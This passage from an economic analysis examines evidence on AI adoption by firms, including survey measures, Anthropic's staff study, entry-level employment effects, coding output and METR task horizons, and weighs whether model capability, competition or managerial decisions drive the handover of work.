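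The break also makes it hard to tell whether adoption has sped up. On EIG's figures, the old measure grew from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, or about 0.27 percentage points a month, while the new one has grown by about 0.52 points a month. Proportional growth is slower on the new measure, which would take about 26 months to double, compared with roughly 18 for the old one. Because the two measures differ, neither comparison reliably shows how the pace of adoption has changed.

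### Who uses it, and for what

Large firms account for much of the recent growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Saeri and colleagues cite figures showing that use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from 33 percent in January to 42 percent in August.

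Earlier adoption by large firms is hard to explain with the simplest capability-threshold account, since new models go on sale to firms of every size on the same day. The account could still hold if large firms' better-organised data and in-house software teams make the same model work more reliably there. The pattern isn't clear evidence for the competition account either, because large firms may automate early whatever their rivals do.

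The bureau asked an extra, more detailed set of questions between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The higher figure is the share of workers at firms that use AI, and most of those workers may never use it themselves.

Two thirds of the firms using AI said that it only augmented their workers' tasks. Since 18 percent of American firms used AI, at most about 6 percent of them said it had replaced any task. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number, so fewer than 2 percent of American firms reported replacing more.

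Firms have been good at predicting whether they would use AI. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9 percent planned in early 2025 to use it within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with those plans. In the winter survey, firms' answers implied 22 percent within six months, close to what the bureau found by August. A sudden jump in planned use would therefore be a credible early sign of a faster path.

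Official surveys outside the United States show similar growth, though they define AI use differently. Statistics Canada asks about AI used to produce goods or deliver services, as the old American question did, but over twelve months instead of two weeks. The share of firms reporting such use doubled from 6.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2 percent a year later. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. It omits the smallest firms, which lower the American average. Growth in all three places makes a purely national cause, such as an American tax rule, less likely. It doesn't show whether better models or competition caused the growth, because both cross borders.

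### McKinsey's 40 percent

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. The gap between large and small firms therefore widened, as it did in the Census Bureau's data, even though the two sources draw on very different samples.

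McKinsey collected 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. They came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 600 were from large organisations. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on 40 percent would be about four points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 13-point rise.

The survey's respondents do not look like a random sample of firms. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, compared with 22 percent in the Census survey and 42 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees. Size explains part of the difference. The countries covered, the wording, and the kind of people who choose to answer a long questionnaire about AI may explain some of the rest. Among respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 72 percent were executives or senior managers. They may know about their company's plans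 for agents but not whether clerks still check every payment.

The phrase "at least one function" also makes the handover look broader than it is. Across the whole sample, no single function had more than 12 percent of respondents scaling agents. The shares for the eleven functions add up to 84 percent, and about 29 percent of respondents were scaling agents in at least one. Dividing 84 by 29 suggests that organisations scaling agents do so in about three of the eleven functions on average.

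Meanwhile, 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39 percent in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). More agents without more profit could mean that the agents aren't yet reliable enough to save much. It could also mean that rivals adopted the same agents and customers got the savings as lower prices, as the competitive account predicts. Or switching to AI may barely change costs at first, as in the two-step example from Demirer and colleagues. The flat earnings figure fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't help choose among them.

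McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if firms believe that their rivals are moving quickly and that most firms need help to profit. It argues that firms are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change. That could well be true, and it resembles Narayanan's argument about diffusion, but the survey offers little evidence for it. McKinsey compares 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5 percent of earnings to AI, with most of the other respondents. Nearly three quarters of the high performers have redesigned workflows around AI, against a quarter of the others, but profitable firms may simply have more money for redesign.

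### One firm, five answers

A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen equipment has 300 employees. It uses no AI in sales or deliveries, but an AI agent handles its 1,000 supplier bills a month. Clerks approve 700 of the payments, and the agent makes the other 300 alone. For 290 of those, it follows a rule to pay on the due date. For the other 10, in a week when cash is short, it chooses which suppliers will wait.

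| Question | The wholesaler's answer | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Did you use AI in producing goods or services? | No | About 10% of US firms, September 2025 |
| Did you use AI in any business function? | Yes | 22% of US firms, August 2026 |
| Are you scaling agents in at least one function? | Yes | 40% of McKinsey's respondents at large organisations, 22% at smaller ones |
| What share of bills do agents pay without sign-off? | 30% | No economy-wide figure |
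| For what share of bills do agents decide whom to pay and when? | 1% | No economy-wide figure |

A survey of a hundred such wholesalers could therefore report that none of them uses AI, that all of them do, or that AI makes 1 percent of their payment decisions. The table's two figures of 22 percent measure very different things. The Census figure is the share of firms that use AI for anything, and the McKinsey figure is the share of respondents at smaller organisations who say their agents have got past the pilot stage.

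AI vendors tend to ask survey questions that produce high numbers. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57 percent of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, and 16 percent for processes that spanned several teams. The wholesaler's agent would count as handling multi-stage work even if clerks approved all 1,000 payments. McKinsey comes a little closer to measuring sign-off by asking whether a firm has determined when a person needs to validate AI output, but a firm can answer yes whether it requires validation always or almost never.

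### What prompted the change

Few surveys ask firms whether rivals, better models or a management decision prompted them to adopt AI. McKinsey asks about objectives, and about 80 percent of respondents say their organisations want efficiency. A firm that wants lower costs may be responding to a rival's price cut, taking advantage of a model that has just become good enough, or following a new chief executive's orders, so the answer fits all three explanations equally well.

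Interviews come closer, because people can describe how a decision came about. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the economists Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes the companies as a mix of start-ups and century-old firms, including law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. The team scored about 300 uses of AI by the value the firm reported and how much it had to change to get that value. Three routes appear in the interviews: automation ordered from above, experiments by staff, and reorganisation of the firm around AI.

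**Automation from above.** When managers pick a workflow and order its automation, the order often stalls, so these cases support the deliberate-choice account less strongly than they first appear to. Building a good system takes the experts who do the work now, and they are reluctant to build their own replacement. One interviewee in *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, compared it to digging his own grave. At one company, reviewers resisted an automated approval process meant to double their output, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards.

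Inc. Russia describes a firm that hoped AI would let it avoid 90 percent of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. Employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking some applications, although two minutes were supposed to be enough. At ten minutes each, an employee checks six applications an hour instead of thirty, so the staff's caution could cancel most of the gain.

The interpretation of this case depends on whether a two-minute check was enough. If the AI's work was reliable and the staff were protecting their jobs, then workers' choices delayed the handover, and the deliberate-choice account should include workers as well as managers and governments. But if a two-minute check would have missed serious errors, the AI had not reached the threshold and the staff were right. Planting known errors in a sample of applications, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI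 companies, would show whether a two-minute check catches them.

**Employee-led experiments.** Other firms buy licences for everyone and wait for employees to find uses. Under30CEO reports that adoption then stayed uneven and teams settled for narrow uses of modest value. Staff don't always pass the gains on to the firm. One manager complained to the interviewers that employees used the ten hours a week they saved to walk their dogs. This route supports a mild version of the threshold account, since people adopt a tool for a task when it works for them. It also suggests why good models alone may not be enough to automate a whole function, because an employee can automate her own part of bill payment but can't abolish the approval that comes after it.

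**Reorganisation.** The most valuable uses of AI almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines. Firms gave one person or a small team responsibility for a whole workflow, and moved people towards work that AI still does badly, such as dealing with clients. This roughly fits the AI-chain model, in which the big savings arrive only once the firm redraws jobs. It is also evidence for a slower takeover, unless start-ups that never had the old jobs can grow quickly enough to replace established firms.

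There is some evidence that such rivals exist. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that, on average, they would need four times as many employees without it. A competitor with a quarter of the staff is the kind of threat the competitive account requires. But the founders were estimating a situation they had never seen, and their estimates don't show that older firms automated in response.

Qubit reports that much of the AI software that firms bought from outside suppliers was out of date within months because newer models had overtaken it. A manager who has experienced this may put off the next purchase. Rapid progress in AI could therefore delay handovers of operations for a while and then concentrate them in a later period, so a year with few handovers would be weak evidence that AI wasn't good enough.

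### Checking, resistance and regulators

The interviewers also counted how often people mentioned each obstacle. According to Inc. Russia, the volume of AI output they had to check came up 49 times, staff resistance 43 times, and the need for expert review and testing 42 times. Sceptical customers came up 13 times and regulators only 4. In about 5 percent of the uses, time spent checking cancelled out the time saved.

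Checking therefore accounts for 91 of these 151 mentions, as Catalini and colleagues would expect. This also fits the threshold account, since better AI would need less checking. The four mentions of regulators suggest that government decisions were not the main obstacle at these companies. However, a hospital whose lawyers had forbidden it to use Claude couldn't have been in the sample.

Counting obstacles is also a weak test of the effect of competition, because obstacles slow a handover, while rivals would mostly speed it up. Counting the reasons firms gave for starting each project would be a better test.

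About two thirds of the companies said they had hired fewer people than they would have without AI, but only two had laid anyone off by eliminating a role. Nine had cut outside contractors, including one financial company that dropped well over a hundred abroad. The economists' explanation is that if a firm can describe a task precisely enough for an overseas contractor, it can also describe it to an AI. The pattern supports the threshold account, particularly Patel's point about missing context, since outsourced tasks depend less on what people pick up in the office. But contractors are also cheaper and less awkward to dismiss than employees, so firms might cut them first even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work.

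TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* reports that about 11 percent of organisations have reduced hiring, while Qubit and Under30CEO both report two thirds. TechRadar may have mistaken a share of the 300 uses for a share of the companies.

All of these companies were paying customers of the firm that interviewed them. TechRadar points out that the sample leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave up. If a hundred companies had tried it and 42 had stopped because it made too many mistakes, interviews with the remaining 58 would make staff resistance look like a bigger obstacle than unreliable AI. The interviews are good evidence that certain things happen, such as experts refusing to help, but weak evidence of how common they are among American firms in general.

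### Asking about motives

Managers might not give reliable answers when a survey asks why they automated. "The technology was ready" sounds better than "we were afraid of our competitors", and a manager may honestly remember it that way.

The German experiment suggests an alternative. Researchers could describe the same accounts department to every firm, randomly vary two details, and ask whether the firm would drop human sign-off. The details would be whether the firm's main rival has stopped checking its agent's payments and whether the error rate of the firm's own agent has halved. If 20 percent would drop sign-off when neither had happened, 26 percent when only the rival had stopped checking, and 45 percent when only the error rate had halved, the improvement in reliability would have about four times the effect of the rival's change. No manager would have to admit to a motive. The weakness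 is that people would be answering about an invented department, with no money at stake.

People are also unreliable when they describe how they use AI. Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals, 1,000 of them from the general workforce. According to HackerNoon, 65 percent described their use as mainly augmentation, while chat records from August 2025 were split almost evenly between augmentation and automation. People may be understating how much they delegate, but the comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. Someone who works through one report with Claude and then has it translate ten emails could truthfully describe her use as mainly augmentation, even though most of her conversations were automation.

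Executives have predicted AI's effects on their workforce badly, even though firms predicted their own adoption well. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had. The 552 people who answered both times showed the same pattern. Now 39 percent expect a decline. At the same ratio, about 17 percent would report one next year. An analyst should give much less weight to forecasts of smaller workforces than to plans for adopting AI.

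### What companies say in public

One reason to use public documents instead is that a company can face consequences for misleading its investors. To test how much such documents contain, Saeri and colleagues collected 539 of them from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, including an annual report from each company. They used a language model to search for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and people checked every classification.

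Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent, plus or minus eight points, which implies about 65 percent among those ranked below the top 100. Most of these companies probably use AI. Saeri and colleagues note that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, so a lack of disclosure is poor evidence of what a company does internally. Similarly, a company may use AI agents to pay its bills without saying so. Any index built on public filings, including Barr's, has this problem.

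Almost no company acknowledged "competitive dynamics", one of the risks that experts had judged most severe. The term refers to AI developers and states racing ahead at the expense of safety, which a supermarket chain has little reason to mention in its annual report, so the omission doesn't show that companies feel no pressure from rivals. Saeri and colleagues also cite Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), who found that the AI risks in American companies' mandatory filings were mainly legal and competitive. Companies do write about rivals when the danger is to their own business. But lawyers tend to list every danger an investor might later sue over, so such a mention is only weak evidence that rivals determine how fast a company adopts AI.

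Requiring companies to report more would produce better data, but it could also change what they do. After the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. A rule that made firms publish the share of payments their AI agents make without human approval might lead some to bring back clerks to approve payments.

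## Hiring, headcount and output in AI-heavy firms

Companies rarely publish how many people they need for a given amount of work. Anthropic did so in October 2026, in a study of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment records with logs of AI use, output figures, calendars, staff surveys, hiring assessments and 17 interviews. Two of the four authors are Anthropic economists. The other two are a professor at MIT and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

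By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Yet Claude led only 26 percent of the company's AI research and development that month, so people can still direct most of the work even when agents work many more hours than they do.

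Agent hours are a poor measure of how much work AI does. A faster model finishes the same job in less time, so the ratio could fall even as AI takes over more work. Agents spend 80 percent of session time waiting for a person, so if the count includes waiting, six agent hours contain only 1.2 hours of activity. An engineer can also raise the ratio by opening more sessions than she can attend to. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one employee's description of the job.

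The published figures don't give a growth rate either. Agent hours first passed human hours in March, but that count included agents running without an employee directing them. The August figure excludes those agents, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### Fewer juniors in a company that tripled

The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 percent. In Anthropic's April survey of its managers, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Their answers are better evidence of a link to AI than the shares alone, because these managers influence who gets hired. But managers at an AI company may be quick to attribute hiring changes to AI.

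The junior share of hires can fall even if the number of juniors hired doesn't. NDTV reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If technical hiring had also tripled, say from 100 to 300 hires, the junior share could have fallen from 27% to 9% with the number of juniors hired staying at 27.

The number of juniors probably rose. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people while its technical share falls from 61 to 56 percent, as Anthropic's did. Its technical staff grows from 610 to 1,680. If juniors fall from 21 to 14 percent of that staff, their number still rises from about 128 to 235.

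More generally, the number of people a firm needs is its output divided by the output per person. If output grows faster than output per person, the firm hires, even though each unit of output takes less human work. An invented accounts department shows how growth can hide a handover:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices a month | 20,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
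| Invoices per clerk | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Clerks needed | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Clerks per 1,000 invoices | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The number of clerks needed per invoice halves each year. But headcount rises by 50% in the first year, while the firm is growing, and falls by 50% in the second, when growth stops. An analyst who followed only headcount would date the start of the handover a year late.

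At Anthropic, invoices processed per accounts payable employee rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level between December 2025 and May 2026, while engineers' code commits (saved changes to the code) rose to about 5.1 times theirs. If the number of invoices doubled over the same months, the department would still have needed about 43 percent more people. Invoices per person may also rise, even without AI, because the company grows faster than it can hire.

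Outsourcing can also lower headcount. Wallstreetcn lists it, alongside AI assistants and automated review, among the ways Anthropic kept its support staff small. When a contractor answers staff requests, a person still does the work but isn't included in the company's headcount.

### Where the extra output comes from

To estimate AI's contribution, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the period. If an engineer went from 20 to 60 commits a month after adopting an agent, while engineers without one went from 20 to 25, this method would attribute 35 of the 40 extra commits to the agent, because the other 5 would probably have happened anyway.

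This method removes lasting differences between engineers, so it doesn't matter if the adopters were always more productive. It also removes changes that affected everyone in a given month. However, it can't remove the effect of a large project that led an engineer to adopt an agent and would have produced more commits even without the agent.

More commits would mean little if the code were worse, so the team compared agent-written and human-written code for the same employee, in the same month and part of the codebase. The share of code that was deleted or reversed within 90 days did not differ significantly between the two. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but design mistakes can take longer than three months to cause trouble.

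People can't read most of what the agents write. Financial Express reports that reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions would take engineering and research employees 424 hours a week. Someone who read for 40 hours a week would get through 9 percent of it. Much of that text may not need reading, since agents produce long records of routine steps when they test programs. Still, at this volume people have to choose what to check, and staff now arrange for agents to review each other's work.

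The share of employees' interactive AI sessions spent on managing agents also rose, from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Anthropic calls this "meta-work", and it includes writing standing instructions, building monitoring tools and supervising several agents at once. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, but a share of sessions could correspond to much more or much less of the working day.

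Supervision limits how far headcount can fall. If an agent cuts the time to process an invoice from ten minutes to one but adds four minutes of supervision, the firm needs half as many clerks rather than a tenth as many. A fast handover requires supervision per invoice to fall too, either because the agents need less or because the firm stops providing it.

Some of the extra output doesn't replace any human work. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. This work included small fixes and useful but inessential dashboards. A firm that doubles its output this way has more software, but the extra work doesn't make any employee redundant, because nobody was doing it before.

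In August 2025, more than half of the respondents to the same survey said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, which gives a useful baseline for judging speed. A year later, agents were working six times as many hours as people. Repeating the delegation question would show more directly than this ratio how much the need for people had changed.

Outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the October study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian article. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like a company that can grow without hiring in proportion. According to the study itself, much of what Anthropic does can't be copied across the economy. Its staff build the agents, and customer demand grew so fast that it could automate work and hire at the same time.

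### Young workers at other firms

McCrory, one of the study's authors, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market. Unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June (Fortune, 2026). But a national average can hide a large change among people looking for their first job.

The most influential evidence of such a change comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records from the software provider ADP covering millions of American workers. It also found no economy-wide displacement. But in June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

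The 19 percent figure measures how far young workers' employment in the most AI-exposed jobs fell relative to their employment in other jobs, not the share of their jobs that disappeared. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young workers' employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed 40 percent of jobs and grew by 10 percent in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is a gap of 19 percent. If employment in the other jobs had stayed flat, the gap would have been 11 percent.

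Comparing employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs counts people who move between the two groups twice. Suppose each group has 100 young workers. If ten who would have become junior analysts become nurses instead, the groups have 90 and 110 workers. The exposed group is then 18 percent smaller than the other, although as many young people are employed as before. This could still harm those ten people and leave firms short of experienced analysts later, but it is different from losing 18 percent of all entry-level work.

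The gap arises mainly because firms hire fewer young people, not because more of them leave or lose their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace human work. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, adds that the declines are in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, while employment of experienced workers has risen in jobs people learn through practice. This fits the capability-threshold account, because current models are trained on written material such as manuals rather than on practical experience in the workplace.

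The gap is growing more slowly than the headlines suggest. The original paper put it at 13 percent in 2025, and a November 2025 version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 16 percent after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms. They have since enlarged the data and changed how they process it. The Greek news site Newsit gives 15 percent as the July 2025 figure comparable to the latest 19 percent. On that basis, the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months, rather than the six implied by comparing the latest figure with the original 13 percent.

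### Three objections and a rival explanation

The authors call their findings descriptive and list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education. Some of the occupations were already diverging before generative AI spread, so the trend might have continued without it. The pattern is also stronger among ADP's clients than in national surveys. If ADP serves an unusual mix of firms, the national gap could be real but considerably smaller.

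Remote work is a plausible rival explanation. Work done on a screen is often both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. Firms whose staff work at home may find beginners harder to train, and so might hire fewer of them even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap persists when they control for remote work, and also when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

Controlling for remote work means comparing jobs that are about equally easy to do from home but differ in their exposure to AI. This works well if there are many such jobs. If nearly all jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, the result depends on a few unusual occupations, and the effects of remote work and AI become hard to separate.

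*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) gives the remote-work explanation some support. Fairlie and Wu used the monthly household survey from which the US government calculates unemployment, and looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work.

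Fairlie and Wu's main finding is that graduate unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is usually almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so comparing July with March would show an increase even in a normal year. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. None of these comparisons showed a significant rise.

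They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including this group raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but the rate showed no significant increase in 2026.

These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now works in a café lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also compare 2026 with the previous four years. If AI had reduced junior hiring a little in each of those years, the earlier summers would already include part of the effect. Their finding is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, which a very fast handover might have caused, but weaker evidence against a gradual change.

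Pay could fall instead of employment, as it does in some versions of the model by Korinek and colleagues. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study instead finds changes in employment but not in base pay.

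The two studies cover different workers and different measures of pay, so both could be right. But the wage effect is largest for service workers, at 24.3 percent, and absent for top earners. This pattern is strange for a technology that mostly does office work, and suggests that something else was slowing wage growth for low-paid workers. The Decoder mentions a Danish study of 25,000 workers that found no measurable change in wages or hours despite high AI use.

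### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI rely on the employer's stated cause instead of a comparison group, and employers have reasons to give one cause rather than another. A chief executive who says AI made the jobs unnecessary sounds more capable than one who admits to hiring too many people.

When the payments company Block cut staff and linked the decision to AI, former employees said the cuts were more likely downsizing after a pandemic hiring spree, according to Futurism. They may be right, though laid-off employees don't necessarily know why the board made the cuts. Both causes can also contribute. If a company dismisses 1,000 people and AI could do the work of 100 of them, a count based on its announcement would include either all 1,000 as AI job losses or none.

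The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat. He argues that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. This objection assumes something like the capability-threshold account. But a firm under pressure from rivals might cut staff before AI can do their work, either by mistake or because it expects a better model soon. AI would then be a cause of the layoffs, even though it couldn't replace the people who were laid off.

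Announcements also miss most of what the payroll study measures, because a company that stops hiring juniors has nothing to announce. The companies Anthropic interviewed likewise reported reduced hiring much more often than layoffs.

A department can shrink a long way without dismissing anyone. Suppose 15 percent of an accounts department's staff leave each year and the firm replaces none of them. A department of 100 would have 85 people after one year, 72 after two and 52 after four, but it would take almost ten years to reach 20.

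Layoffs can therefore help distinguish the fastest handovers from slower ones. A firm that needed only 20 of those 100 people within two years could not wait for the rest to resign. It would have to dismiss them or, as Anthropic has tried to do, find them other work. Anthropic's longer-serving employees were 50 percent more likely to change departments in any given month in 2026 than in 2025. If many firms were handing over whole functions this quickly, there should be many layoffs or transfers, whatever reasons the firms gave.

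### More code than finished software

Both studies of output outside Anthropic concern programmers, whose work leaves detailed records. One covered 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to use AI. Their pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline.

This case is useful because the company ordered its engineers to use an agent. When engineers choose for themselves, those with the most to gain may adopt first, and an order reduces this selection. The order is also an example of a deliberate choice changing how people work, although the company may have given it because rivals were using AI or because the models had become good enough.

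A developer who knows that management is counting pull requests can split one large change into two small ones, which doubles the count without producing any more software. Even when the changes are real, customers don't benefit until the company releases them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent.

Amdahl's law may explain the difference, because someone also has to decide what to build, test it and approve it. Suppose coding takes 36 of the 100 hours that a release requires. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster, coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77. The same team can then produce 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the other work would take 64 hours, so the increase could not exceed 56 percent.

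If this explanation is right, handing over only coding to AI soon reaches a limit, and faster growth depends on handing over decisions and checks as well. Alternatively, each release might contain more than it used to, in which case the 30 percent understates the gain. Or AI might encourage people to start projects they never finish, which would make much of the extra activity worth little.

Headcount forecasts depend heavily on which measure an analyst uses. A company that wanted to keep its output constant could manage with 64 percent fewer people if output per person rose by 180 percent, but with only 23 percent fewer if it rose by 30 percent. Using commits to predict staffing could therefore make a slow handover to AI look fast.

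The same caution applies to Anthropic's fivefold rise in commits. Deals closed per salesperson rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, and a closed deal is nearer to a finished result than a commit is. But demand for AI was growing rapidly, and rising demand also makes salespeople look more productive.

### What headcount reveals about speed and cause

The best staffing measure of how fast AI is taking over a firm's operations is how much human labor, including supervisors' and contractors', the firm needs for a fixed amount of finished work. For accounts, this could be hours worked per 1,000 correctly paid invoices. A firm's growth doesn't distort this measure, and it includes the time people spend managing AI agents. Junior hiring is a useful early sign because firms can cut it before they dismiss anyone, but it needs a comparison with hiring of similar workers in jobs less exposed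 to AI.

Neither measure is much help in explaining why a firm changed. Three accounts departments that each go from 20 clerks to 10 could have identical payroll records, even if one made the cuts after a rival lowered its prices, another after a new model started matching bills reliably, and the third because the finance director ordered them.

Anthropic staff describe a mixture of causes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employees take on harder problems as soon as a new model is available, which fits the capability-threshold account. But one employee also described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. That pressure could come from rivals, managers or both, and in each case it would reduce the need for junior engineers.

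Headcount data would be more informative about competition if researchers could link them to each firm's AI use. If the competitive account is right, some job losses should appear at firms that use little AI but whose rivals use a lot. For example, a wholesaler that never bought an AI agent might dismiss half its clerks because its customers left for a cheaper competitor.

The payroll study's adjustment for firm-wide changes would hide this effect. The adjustment compares workers in different occupations at the same firm, so if the wholesaler cut its clerks and drivers by the same proportion, the adjustment would remove the loss. This makes sense for isolating AI's effect on particular jobs, but a test of the competitive account would need to include those losses and compare the wholesaler with similar firms whose rivals had not automated.

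## Whether handovers follow new models, rivals or decisions

The date of a handover can suggest a cause that payroll records don't show. If an accounts department stopped checking its agent's payments two weeks after a better model came out, it was probably waiting for a more reliable model. If it stopped just after a competitor cut its prices, in a month with no new model, competition is the more likely cause. A change that took effect on the first day of the budget year suggests that someone decided on it in a meeting months earlier.

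To use dates in this way, an analyst has to know when AI became good enough for the work, when rivals handed their own work to AI, and when managers, AI developers or governments made their decisions. The first date is the easiest to establish, because researchers can test a model without any firm's cooperation.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures an AI agent's ability by its task horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each task length, measured by the time people take. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually works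 several times faster.

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent models have improved faster. Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as 129 days (just over four months), and a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts it at about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

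A department that pays bills needs an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and an 80 percent horizon of two. If the same curve holds at higher reliability, the agent reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes. If every horizon doubles every four months, agents would complete the ten-hour task 80 percent of the time after nine months and 99 percent of the time after 31. A firm that needs 99 percent reliability on ten-hour tasks would therefore be right to wait about two and a half years after reading that AI can do them.

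The 99 percent figure is an extrapolation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar.

An average success rate can also hide how consistent an agent is on individual tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned to identify the tasks the agent always gets right could hand those over immediately instead of treating every task as equally uncertain, so a handover could come earlier without any change in the model.

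In May 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test can't locate the task length at which an agent starts to fail if it contains too few tasks of that length. METR also doesn't measure every model, and lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a measured time horizon. An analyst trying to match handovers in late 2026 to improvements in AI would know the release dates but might not know how large each improvement was.

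Horizons are also weak evidence about ordinary office work. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a computer can check the results. The people and agents attempting them start with about as much context as a new hire. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. These findings support Patel's argument that tests leave out much of what a job needs.

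### Does success arrive in jumps?

METR's curve is steep. In the example, agents' success rate on the ten-hour task would rise from 20% to 80% within about 19 months. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call this pattern a crashing wave, because workers whose tasks are of the affected length would see AI go quickly from useless to capable. In a rising tide, AI improves gradually at short and long tasks together. The nine MIT researchers tested which pattern fits ordinary work.

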